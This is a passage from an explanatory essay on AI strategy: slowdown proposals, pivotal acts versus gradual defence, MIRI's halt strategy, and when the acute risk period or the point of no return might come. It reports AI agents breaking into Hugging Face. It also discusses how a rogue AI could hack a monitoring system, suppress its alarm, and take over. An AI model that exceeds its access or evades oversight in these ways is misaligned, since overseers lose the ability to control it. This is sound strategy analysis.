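The disagreement is mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes its underlying view as that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If so, a year or two might be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that,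 so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

If Lifland is wrong about alignment, his proposal would make people wait years longer for AI's benefits. Amodei's proposal is more dangerous if he is wrong, because a year or two might run out with the main problems unsolved and nothing in place to extend it. Neither has experimental evidence for his view of whether that is enough time. But an agreement that can be extended, like Plan A's pause, doesn't require anyone to guess the right length in advance.

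### What restraint has achieved so far

OpenAI temporarily paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It released Astra in September and GPT-6 Cyber in November, by which time its researchers were describing their work on Astra's successor. OpenAI improved its testing after the break-in, and Astra passed the test based on the incident. But the company could have built that test without pausing, so the better testing is weak evidence for what a pause can achieve. The pause does show that a company will interrupt some of its work after a serious failure, which is easier to justify to investors than slowing down because of a danger nobody has seen yet.

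Anthropic has since made a small commitment that doesn't depend on an incident. In his second essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei promises that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. He calls this an experiment and a first small step.

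Häggström is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that the self-improvement he fears will take six more generations. Six waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because the previous model could continue capabilities research during each wait.

The commitment would be worth more if Anthropic used the new model for safety work during the wait, which the quoted promise allows but doesn't require. In the invented example, 10,000 AI researchers working only on safety for 14 days would do about 380 researcher-years of work, more than the 100 humans did in three years. The company would still need projects ready on the first day and enough people to check the results.

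Amodei's broader proposal needs other companies and governments to take part. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay, and that OpenAI also promised to let in independent evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow progress by themselves. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies to limit the rate of progress are legally difficult and will need government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

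## How the acute risk period could end

A slowdown gives people more time to work on the danger from AI, but the acute risk period lasts until something removes that danger. It could end through a new technology, an agreement between governments, a handover to aligned AI, or many smaller improvements that together make a catastrophe unlikely. These endings differ in how long the safety would last and whether it would have a clear start date.

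### MIRI's chain of reasoning

MIRI's 2017 argument starts from a good long-run future and asks what would most likely have led to it, then asks the same question about the answer, and so on. MIRI arrived at eight steps, each of which depends on the next:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. Before that, a stable period gives people time to gain the knowledge and judgement they need.
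3. Before the stable period, the acute risk period ends.
4. A technology that reduces the risk ends it.
5. AGI systems that carry out specific tasks develop this technology.
6. These systems are "minimal aligned AGI".
7. A careful project builds them, with a lead over its competitors and a detailed understanding of how its system works.
8. Earlier still, leading researchers choose approaches to AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

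MIRI put ending the risk before deciding the long-run future because it feared making permanent mistakes in a hurry. Ending the risk also requires much less agreement, since people with very different ideas about the long-run future can still agree that humanity shouldn't die out in the next ten years. Ord recommends a similar order in *The Precipice* (2020), where humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs for a "long reflection" on what to do with its future.

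The same reasoning explains why MIRI wanted AGI that carries out specific tasks. An AI told to solve a particular engineering problem needs to know much less about what is good than one told to create the best possible world, which would need a correct account that nobody has. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the risk, and thought a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough to end it.

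"Minimal aligned AGI" means aligned AGI with no more capability than it needs to end the acute risk period. Some readers took it to mean "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as possible before deployment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected this reading in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explaining that developers should make alignment their top priority, build in large safety margins, and keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, because each extra capability also has to be aligned and adds another way to fail.

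Even with a deliberately weak system, Bensinger wanted a plan that would work, or at least fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than intended. One reader asked whether developers could run a system with a known flaw as long as they kept it too small for the flaw to matter. Bensinger replied that a team that had to rely heavily on this approach for its first AGI would probably be in a really bad state. He preferred a system that never looks for harmful solutions to one that looks for them but lacks the hardware to find them.

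He also corrected people who had read the eight steps as MIRI's own plan. The steps describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, so they don't imply that things probably will go well. MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and its research was aimed at the eighth step.

The seventh step would require a project with strong security, secrecy about its research, and a commitment to the common good. Its managers would have to accept a decision by the technical leaders to delete the code or abandon the project. The developers would also need to know what problem each part of the system was working on, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unexpected weaknesses. MIRI believed in 2017 that no project met all these conditions. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI met them in July 2026, when it took days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face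 break-in.

### Pivotal acts

People often discuss MIRI's fourth step as a "pivotal act", a single large action that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI burning all GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models.

Yudkowsky's argument for needing something so drastic starts with a company that has built an aligned AI. A competitor could still build a misaligned one six months later. If the company stopped that competitor, an open-source group might build one a year later. The aligned AI therefore has to stop everyone from building a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky thinks any AI strong enough to do this would be too strong to be safe without alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept an AGI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which shows how bad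 he thinks the alternatives are.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, though he agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if someone ran an incredibly powerful unaligned AI. He argues that aligned AI systems could shorten the period of risk by advancing alignment research and demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. They could also use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively, and none of these contributions would have to be decisive on its own.

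Christiano also objects to the power a pivotal act requires. A company able to destroy the world's chips against the will of governments could also dictate a new world order. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. This power is also a problem for MIRI's ordering, because a group that gains overwhelming power by ending the danger may end up deciding the long-run future in a hurry.

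Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts that humanity needs a large change of direction but doesn't want one institution to impose it. If a company intended to burn everyone's GPUs, its competitors would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake and would hurry to carry out their own plans first. The company would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether those employees might steal the AI to pursue their own idea of the greater good.

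Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and include devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies could design and install the parts separately. He claims that trying this is safer and more practical than leaving it to one company, but not that it would succeed.

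Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than his only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter doubted that anyone could make such a system secure, since software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complex enough for a rogue AI to hack. The AI could then suppress the alarm until it was out of reach.

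These are good objections to the immune system, but they don't rule out smaller improvements adding up. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls the alternative a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each do something undramatic. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two and prefers the term "AI defense system". It leaves open the form of the defence but keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that somebody align an AI capable enough to help with it.

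### An event or a gradual decline

If Yudkowsky is right, the risk stays high until somebody carries out the pivotal act, then drops sharply, ending the acute risk period. Partial improvements might barely reduce the risk, since a single developer they don't affect could still destroy the world.

If Christiano, Critch and Carlsmith are right, the risk could decline gradually, with no obvious last day, so people would have to choose what level of risk counts as the end. A gradual decline can be very dangerous if it is slow. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 10% a year and improvements cut it by a fifth each year (invented figures). It would take about 21 years to fall to 0.1% a year, and the total risk over that time would be about 40%. If the risk halved each year instead, it would reach 0.1% in about seven years, and the total would be about 19%.

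The calculation assumes that the improvements affect every source of risk. If half of the original 10% came from developers the improvements didn't reach, the risk could never fall below 5% a year. Whether something pivotal is necessary depends largely on the size of this unaffected risk. It would be small if only a few companies could build dangerous AI and all of them were subject to the same rules, but large if anyone with ordinary hardware could build it.

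### MIRI's present position: an international halt

MIRI no longer works mainly on the eighth step. It focused on technical research until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). In January 2024, MIRI (2024) said alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also noticed that, after the release of ChatGPT, many more people were willing to discuss the danger.

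In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI put public communication and policy change first. It had become relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. In the communications strategy it published the next month, MIRI (2024) states its goal as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. MIRI also asks governments and companies for a less drastic step, an "off switch", meaning the rules, controls and procedures they would need if they later decided to stop. By the end of 2025, MIRI had drafted an international agreement but still supported a little technical research.

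In the 2017 chain, AGI was supposed to help end the danger and so make the stable period possible. Under the new strategy, governments create stability first, without AGI, and people work out how to build AGI safely afterwards. One commenter on the communications strategy, who puts the chance of extinction from AI below 20%, thought it premature to shut down a whole field because of largely informal arguments, especially when AI would probably be very good for people alive today.

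A halt suspends the acute risk period more than it ends it, because people would still know how to build AI and might start again. MIRI says that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, and it wants humanity to build such systems once people know how to do so safely. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats a global pause as a "waystation", a useful milestone after which people still need a route to safety. For MIRI's leaders, that route was to enhance human intelligence.

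A halt could count as an end if it lasted indefinitely. Carlsmith calls this kind of outcome "costly non-failure" because humanity avoids losing control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. A commenter on *Paths and waystations in AI safety* proposed a looser standard, under which the endgame is reached once existential risk from AI is negligible for long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future. A halt of several decades might meet this standard, provided people were confident it would last.

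That confidence would be hard to get. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects that a halt would be hard to sustain for decades. Many groups might eventually be able to build dangerous AI, a new government might withdraw from the agreement, and it is hard to verify that nobody is doing research on algorithms. If the chance of collapse were 2% each year (an invented figure), a halt would have only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years.

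Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also considers when it would be right to lift a halt. He assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, waiting another year improves humanity's chances only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy for at least the first few years. But requiring a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes could keep a halt in place after it had started to do more harm than good.

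### Handover and defence

A successful handover wouldn't end the danger by itself either, because competitors could still build a misaligned AI. The trusted AI would have to help humans stop this or defend against it, through better monitoring, an agreement between governments, or a technology like the one in MIRI's fourth step. Handover is a way to do this work much faster, but the acute risk period ends only when the work succeeds.

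*The Checklist*, an outline of what succeeding at AI safety would involve, describes a final stage in which the company no longer needs to make major decisions itself and has probably already made its most important ones. A commenter asked for a clear exit plan, with an argument that the world at that point would be acceptable. The request is reasonable because a plan that stops when the company hands over its decisions leaves open who controls the AI, what other developers are doing, and whether humans could still change their minds.

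The acute risk period could also end if the world became too hard for misaligned AI to take over. AI could help prove the world's software secure, piece by piece, if that turns out to be practical. Carlsmith adds that a rogue system has fewer easy ways to gain money and influence when well-behaved AI systems already compete throughout the economy, though he doubts that this is the best place to focus.

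Defenders have to keep raising the danger threshold for as long as AI keeps improving. In the invented example, AI progresses at 12 times the human pace just before it reaches the threshold. To keep the threshold out of reach, defenders would have to raise it by a year's worth of human-pace progress every month. If AI development stopped at some level, they would only have to raise the threshold above that level once and keep it there.

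Carlsmith expects, but isn't certain, that defences alone won't be enough for superintelligence, since people would need superhuman monitoring to contain superhuman strategies. If he is right, defences alone could end the acute risk period only if nobody built superintelligence. Otherwise, they would mainly provide time to align it.

Stronger defences could also weaken another restraint on AI, the threat of sabotage. Some people hope countries will hold back from building dangerous systems because rivals would sabotage the projects, for example with cyberattacks. But secure software that stops a rogue AI might also protect a reckless project from sabotage. Carlsmith thinks relying on this threat looks dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while countries can't defend themselves well.

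### Would the risk stay low?

All these endings are worth much more if humanity is fairly safe afterwards. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped for such safety in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he wrote of civilisations that pass safely through a "time of perils" after their technology becomes powerful enough to destroy them. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during "the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from unaligned AI alone at one in ten, but thought humanity could reduce the total risk to a tolerable level.

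The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He points out that if existential risk stays high, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this century. People who think the risk is very high often conclude that reducing it now is astronomically valuable, but this follows only if we are in a time of perils, meaning that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doesn't think the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing wisdom or settlements in space, are strong enough.

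If the risk is the same in each century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (1 − risk per century)¹⁰. At a risk of 10% per century, the chance is about 35%, and at 0.1% it is about 99%. The difference grows over longer periods.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving a hundred centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

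How much it helps to reduce the risk now also depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose the risk this century is 10% and people manage to halve it. If every later century also carries a 10% risk, the average time humanity survives rises from 9 centuries to 9.5. If every later century carries a risk of only 0.1%, the average rises from 900 centuries to 950, a gain a hundred times as large.

Thorstad's criticism doesn't require certainty that the risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that the later risk falls to 0.1% and a 90% chance that it stays at 10%, halving this century's risk still gains more than five centuries on average. But almost all of this gain comes from the less likely case, so the result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. People alive today also have a reason to avoid a catastrophe this century, whatever happens in later ones.

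Ending the acute risk period from AI wouldn't by itself bring the risk down to 0.1% per century. Carlsmith's figure for other dangers, 0.1% a year, comes to roughly 10% per century, which is the high-risk case in the table. Ord's estimates imply about 7% for this century from everything except unaligned AI. To reach 0.1% per century, humanity would also have to become far safer from pandemics, nuclear war and technologies that don't exist yet. Aligned AI might help with all of these, but Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if the years after the creation of safe superintelligence were still quite dangerous in other ways.

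A record of survival can't provide the evidence soon enough. If the risk were 0.1% per century, humanity would have only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 centuries, so ruling out a higher risk with any confidence would take a record about that long. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, which is good evidence that natural dangers such as asteroids are rare, but almost no evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, because these have existed for decades at most.

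To judge whether the acute risk period had ended, people would have to look at what keeps each danger low. For pandemics, it would be encouraging if realistic tests repeatedly showed that countries could detect and contain an engineered virus faster than it spread. For AI, developers would need to show that aligned systems stay aligned as they design their successors, and that no small group could secretly build a dangerous system. Agreements would have to survive changes of government and serious attempts to cheat. People would also need a reliable way to find and control the dangers of new technologies before they spread. For biology, the trend may currently be in the wrong direction. Carlsmith thinks AI could put dangerous abilities in more people's hands faster than defences improve.

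## How these milestones differ from dates of arrival

Whether the acute risk period has ended depends on defences and agreements as well as on AI. The point at which it becomes too late to prevent a catastrophe also depends on all three, and it may come long before the catastrophe itself.

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that people should plan around this moment, which he called the point of no return. A career plan that takes a long time to produce results may become useless years before AI systems rule the world and order humans about, which is what the phrase "AI takeover" suggests. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return might also come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI or the world economy doubles in four years, two milestones that forecasters commonly used.

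He found the same idea in Ord's work on existential risk. Ord recommends focusing on the time when people can still do something about a disaster. The effects of climate change, for example, come so long after their causes that people might lose the chance to prevent the worst of them well before they happen.

### Three ways to lose influence

In the first of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release an unaligned system. The company could oppose it only with its own unaligned system. People lose their influence once it is too late to persuade the competitors, even though the AI might need years to conquer the world.

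The second example doesn't require superhuman AI. Many weak, narrow systems spread through the economy, and capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. The systems make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. People may still see the danger and know what to do about it, but the time to do more research or build a political movement was earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

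In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions use it to dominate public debate, and everything becomes so tribal that governments and AI companies never take the risk seriously. The community of people worried about AI could also fall apart or get worse at finding the truth, and might then fail to recognise a good plan.

Only the first example includes a system that might be past the danger threshold. In the other two, people lose their influence while AI still can't take over by itself, so a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive would give them no warning.

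The events of 2026 fit the second example only partly. President Trump rejected a slowdown, but the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slower pace. Political will can also return, for instance if AI causes mass unemployment and voters elect a government that wants to restrict it. A loss of political influence is therefore a point of no return only if recovery would take longer than the time left, or if governments have become too dependent on AI to turn against it.

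### Is there a single point?

In the forum LessWrong's review of its 2020 posts, one reviewer of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that people must act before an outcome to prevent it. But the reviewer objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, because it depends on what the planners can do.

The reviewer compared this to catching a falling ball in a net that can stop only a certain amount of momentum. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing how strong the net is. For example, a 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s has to catch it within two seconds, and a net twice as strong has to catch it within four.

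In the comments on the original post, Kokotajlo preferred lobbying and policy research as long as there was no organised opposition, because a public campaign might turn AI risk into a partisan fight. A reader replied that companies would outspend the lobbyists, so forcing a delay would probably take a popular movement. If the reader was right, heavy spending by AI companies might shut out lobbyists while a mass movement still had a chance, and the point of no return would then come earlier for the lobbyists than for the movement.

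The reviewer also doubted that people would lose influence suddenly enough for anyone to date the loss. An AI takeover would happen on a definite day, but people may have been losing influence for decades. They lost some when OpenAI launched, for example, and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work in 1960 to work on alignment. The reviewer thought someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should believe most of the loss has already happened.

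Kokotajlo had conceded in the original post that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun years ago. He told the reviewer that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when the remaining influence "mostly dries up". He also offered to describe the single date as a toy model if he revised the post.

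If influence declines gradually, the date of the point of no return depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Suppose influence shrinks by 5% a month from December 2026 (an invented rate). Half of it is gone after about 14 months, in early 2028, and nine-tenths after 45 months, in September 2030. The forecaster also has to fix a starting date. If the loss is always measured from the present, someone who repeats the calculation a year later will again find that nine-tenths of the remaining influence disappears in 45 months, so the point of no return never gets any closer.

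People can choose between plans without a single date, though. On the same figures, a one-year project delivers its results when 54% of today's influence is left, and a four-year plan does so when about 9% is left. The four-year plan would have to produce more than six times as much to be the better choice.

Influence might not fall steadily, either. Another commenter observed that each year people have less power to change the outcome but understand better which changes to aim for. Safety researchers might therefore have more influence once the window opens, then lose most of it within months.

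A dated point of no return is still useful if the forecaster specifies whose influence it refers to and which actions it covers. It works best when there is a real deadline, such as a vote on a law or the start of a training run that a company won't interrupt. For influence in general, forecasting how fast it will decline is more accurate than giving a date.

### What the dates depend on

An arrival-based milestone describes an AI system or its effects. For example, an Open Philanthropy report on how fast AI might advance defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Whether a system meets this definition doesn't depend on who is trying to influence AI or how well companies protect their computers.

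Strategic milestones depend on how quickly decision-makers can act and what safeguards exist. A chief executive who can stop a training run in a day keeps the ability to prevent a disaster for longer than a legislator who needs a year to pass a law. Better security or a new treaty can also extend the time left to prevent a disaster without changing when AGI arrives.

People can also shift the dates by acting on the forecast. If a company hears that the window will probably close in July and improves its monitoring, the window closes later, and the forecast was useful even though its date was wrong. If a rival government hears the same forecast and speeds up its own AI programme, the window may close earlier.

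Forecasts can change arrival dates too, but mainly by leading people to change the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would change that pace deliberately. In a Lawfare podcast episode, Kokotajlo discusses why he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Anyone forecasting superintelligence needs to estimate how likely such policies are, as well as how the technology will develop.

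Economic growth is a different kind of arrival-based milestone because it depends on how widely people use AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo quotes Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, so this means about 30%, enough to double it in under three years. Kokotajlo thinks growth is overrated as a measure because he expects the point of no return to come first. In an extreme case, regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until a misaligned system suddenly disempowered humanity.

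Christiano wasn't convinced. According to Kokotajlo, he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then use each generation of AI to raise growth in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful, but it didn't change his view much.

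This disagreement depends heavily on how quickly people adopt AI. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. A long delay would favour Kokotajlo, since capability could keep rising while most offices still worked as before. But growth might accelerate well before AI does half of all knowledge work, so the estimate doesn't refute Christiano.

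Strategic milestones are generally harder to verify than arrival dates. Researchers can test what an AI system does, and statistics offices publish growth figures. A company could also measure when the window opens by comparing safety teams that have the latest AI with teams that don't. But nobody can rerun history to find out whether an action at a given time would still have worked. A forecaster who gave the point of no return a 20% chance of coming within five years may not know whether it came, even after the five years have passed.

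Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people pay too much attention to dates of any kind. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), she argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong plan, and that a plan upset by every change is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people abandon promising projects because the greatest benefits might not come until 2029, even though the projects could have done some good before then.

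One reply agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but argued that dates still matter. A campaigner needs to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, and whether the people making them will remember what anyone says now. Both depend on when people will make those decisions, which the date of AGI indicates only indirectly. Elmore's advice works well for a pause campaign, which she wants to succeed as soon as possible whatever the date, but less well for someone deciding whether to spend four years in training.

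### The milestones on one calendar

The calendar below is invented. It uses the six-month window from the running example (four years of progress at eight times the human pace) and assumes that nobody slows AI down.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | AI greatly speeds up safety research, and the window opens |
| March 2028 | AI has almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, and crunch time begins |
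| April 2028 | People outside the company reach the point of no return |
| July 2028 | AI crosses the danger threshold and the window closes, with the acute risk period now under way |
| September 2028 | AGI arrives, in the sense of AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks |
| March 2029 | Superintelligence is beyond human control, and crunch time ends |
| January 2032 | The world economy grows ten times as fast as it does today |

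In this example, the point of no return comes in April because outsiders need three months to get the company or the government to act. The company's executives could stop a training run within days, so they keep their influence until almost the end of June. In other circumstances, people might keep some influence past the danger threshold if the AI systems beyond that point still accepted correction. The acute risk period has no end date in the example because that depends on what people do about the danger.

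Suppose a student starts a four-year training plan in December 2026, while a team starts a one-year project to build better tests for sabotage by AI. The student finishes in December 2030 and the team in December 2027.

| Date used for planning | Four-year training plan | One-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Window opens (January 2028) | 35 months late | 1 month early |
| Point of no return for outsiders (April 2028) | 32 months late | 4 months early |
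| Window closes (July 2028) | 29 months late | 7 months early |
| AGI arrives (September 2028) | 27 months late | 9 months early |
| Economic growth accelerates (January 2032) | 13 months early | 49 months early |

If the student plans around the date for economic growth, the training seems to leave more than a year for useful work. For every other date, the training finishes more than two years too late. The team is in time for all the dates, and the company could use the team's tests throughout the window.

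The choice of date would matter more to the team if its project took six months longer than planned. It would then finish in June 2028, three months before AGI and one month before the window closed, but two months too late for outsiders to get anyone to act on the results. The tests might still be useful if the team worked inside the company and its executives were ready to act on the results.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post concluded that most graduate study is a bad idea for people who expect AI soon, because it means spending years on relatively unimportant work to get a credential. But nobody has a calendar like the one above, and a plan that fails on the most likely date can still be the best choice. Suppose the point of no return will come in either April 2028 or April 2036, with equal probability. The student can start work now and produce one unit of useful research a year, or train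 for four years and then produce three a year.

| | Point of no return in April 2028 | Point of no return in April 2036 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work now | 1.3 units | 9.3 units | 5.3 units |
| Train first | 0 | 16 units | 8 units |

Training is better on average, even though it has a 50% chance of producing nothing. If the early date were 90% likely, starting now would be better, averaging 2.1 units against 1.6. The calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable in both cases. If work shortly before the window is worth much more, starting now becomes more attractive. Kokotajlo later added that someone considering graduate school should also account for other points of no return, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

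Each milestone is useful for different decisions:

| Milestone | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the window | Deciding when to buy AI labour and which research to leave for it | Comes at different times for different kinds of research |
| Start of crunch time | Deciding when a company should have moved its AI labour to safety | Companies hold most of the evidence |
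| Point of no return | Setting the latest useful finishing date for a project or career plan | Differs from person to person, and is very hard to observe |
| Close of the window | Deciding when safeguards must be ready and when containment may stop being enough | Moves whenever defences change |
| End of the acute risk period | Checking whether a plan would remove the danger or only postpone it | May have no clear last day |
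| Arrival of AGI | Comparing forecasts of what AI will be able to do | People define it differently, and it may come too late to guide safety work |
| Faster economic growth | Planning for changes in jobs, taxes and investment | May come years after the capability that causes it |
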